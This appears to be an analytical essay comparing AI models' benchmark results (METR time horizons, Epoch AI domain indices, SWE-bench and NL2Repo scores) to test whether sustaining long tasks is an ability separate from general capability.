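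METR's time horizons are one way to check whether the pattern extends to longer tasks. For models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the table compares the results of Ho and colleagues' formula with METR's estimates on its original tasks.

| Model | Horizon predicted from capability | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
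| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The three Claude models had time horizons 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as expected from their general capability, while the OpenAI models' horizons were 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 had almost the same capability score, but Claude's horizon was 50% longer. This difference would support the claim that solving hard problems and sustaining long tasks are separate abilities, but it is within METR's uncertainty about any one model. All of METR's tasks also involve software or research, so being better at programming would produce the same pattern as being better at sustaining work.

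### Whether the pattern holds for 2026 models

We can test part of this with Epoch AI's 2026 data, which now include separate indices for mathematics and software. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulty fixed and recalculates a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as we'd expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere.

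Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, were better at software than their general index suggested. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, because the mathematics index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within a point of the general one.

The contrast between the two companies was still visible in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

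| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra was slightly ahead overall and Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. Gaps of two or three points are no bigger than the usual uncertainty in one model's index, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Claude's advantage in software over several generations is stronger evidence, because chance wouldn't easily explain it.

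Models therefore have lasting strengths that a single number misses, at least when mathematics is compared with software. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate hard tasks from long ones, because the software index includes many short repairs. The indices also can't be used to test Douglas's belief that mathematics has advanced faster than software, because Epoch AI scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

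The component might reflect what Anthropic has chosen to work on more than any natural division between abilities. Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. If so, the gap should shrink whenever a developer works on the neglected skill, and the narrowing gap in mathematics is consistent with this.

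### Domains where length means something different

Before either analysis, METR found that one model could have very different time horizons on different kinds of tasks. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Contest mathematics, science questions and software all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were much shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate.

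This looks like strong evidence against a single ability, but it isn't evidence that hard tasks and long tasks require separate ones. Contest mathematics and METR's software tasks were in the same group, and computer use was the exception. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so an agent might understand a task and still miss the button. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, which can give them a web page's structure as text. Whatever the cause, agents failed at tasks lasting minutes, which are too short for sustaining work to be the problem.

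The estimates are rough because several benchmarks had no measured human times, and where METR had only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. Self-driving improved much more slowly than the rest, but that result came from Tesla's cars, so it isn't evidence of how abilities are related within a language model.

Video length had only a small effect on how well models answered questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on how much footage each answer required. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less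 than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero.

METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. A question about a two-hour film may need only three facts from it. Such a task has a long visible history but few stages, as Peng and colleagues define those terms. Success on it is good evidence that models can handle a lot of material, but almost no evidence about whether they can sustain a project.

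### Equal on repairs, unequal on whole projects

The comparison that seems to fit the two-axis claim best comes from November 2026. A table in *From Repositories to Training Environments* includes scores on repairs, command-line tasks and NL2Repo, in which an agent builds an entire project from a written description. These are some of its results, in percent:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo |
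|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 88.8 | 64.6 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6 | 86.6 | 67.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 45.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 differ by only one task in 500 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests short repairs, but Opus 5 is 18.5 points ahead on whole projects. This could mean that the two models are equally good programmers and that Opus 5 is better at sustaining work, but these results alone don't establish that.

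The tie on SWE-bench Verified is much less informative than it looks, because both models scored close to the maximum. Suppose that a single ability explains performance on every benchmark, and that Opus 5's odds of success are always 2.3 times Sol's, as they are on NL2Repo. Opus 5 should then score 98.3% on SWE-bench Verified, only 2.3 points above its actual score. If a dozen of the 500 tasks have tests that reject correct work, that would account for the gap.

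This is a general problem with comparing gaps on different tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. If two models score equally on one test and unequally on another, the reason may only be that the two tests convert capability into scores differently.

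SWE-bench Pro also consists of repairs to existing programs, but its top scores are further from the maximum. Opus 5 leads on it by 14.6 points. If we fit a straight line to the SWE-bench Pro and NL2Repo scores of the ten other published models in the table, it predicts that Opus 5 will lead on NL2Repo by 19.7 points. The actual lead is slightly smaller, so we don't need a special ability to sustain work to explain it.

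Across the 12 models with both scores, the correlation between SWE-bench Pro and NL2Repo is 0.98. SWE-bench Verified, a set of short repairs, is the outlier in the table, correlating with each of them at only about 0.91. For example, Sol and Qwen3.8-Max score almost equally on the whole projects in NL2Repo, and Qwen3.8-Max does better on SWE-bench Pro, but Sol is more than ten points ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

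Defenders of the two-axis view can reasonably reply that SWE-bench Pro describes its tasks as long-horizon too. Perhaps both benchmarks reward the ability to sustain work, and the tie on SWE-bench Verified reflects equal ability rather than a ceiling. The two models also tie on Terminal-Bench, but this is weak support because 89% is close to that benchmark's ceiling. Deciding between these readings would require comparing the models on short tasks that are hard enough for both to fail often.

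The scaffolds may also differ. The paper ran its own models in Claude Code but doesn't say where the closed models' scores came from. If it ran Sol in Claude Code too, it tested an OpenAI model with Anthropic's software. If it copied the developers' figures, each company probably chose a scaffold that suited its model. The choice can matter a lot, since Belcak and colleagues measured 84.4% for Sol on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 12 points below the figure in this table.

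### Training that improves only one kind of work

The model trained in the same paper is better evidence. Training on building whole projects nearly doubled Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's NL2Repo score, to 46.4%, while training on repairs hardly changed it. The trained model still scored only 47.6% on SWE-bench Pro. The line fitted to the ten other models predicts an NL2Repo score of about 29% at that level, so the trained model scored 18 points higher on whole projects than its skill at repairs would suggest.

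The small model also passed GPT-5.5, which scored 45.1% on NL2Repo. On Terminal-Bench, which has shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 73.8% and the small model 40.5%. The two models are far apart on shorter tasks despite being nearly equal on a long one, and none of their scores is near the top or bottom of the scale. The close relationship between SWE-bench Pro and NL2Repo scores therefore holds among models whose developers train them for both kinds of work, but specialized training can break it.

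The effect appeared in models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, which gained between 12.2 and 22.6 points. It also grew with more training, with the largest model reaching 36.5% after 3,000 projects and 46.4% after 5,577, and showing no sign of leveling off.

It is harder to say what the training improved, because NL2Repo so closely resembles the practice exercises. Strength on long tasks could consist of many narrow skills that happen to take a long time to use, such as building Python packages, without any general ability to sustain work. If the model learned to sustain work, it should also have improved on other kinds of long tasks, such as upgrading an old program through several releases or repairing a series of connected bugs, but the paper's other four benchmarks don't include any.
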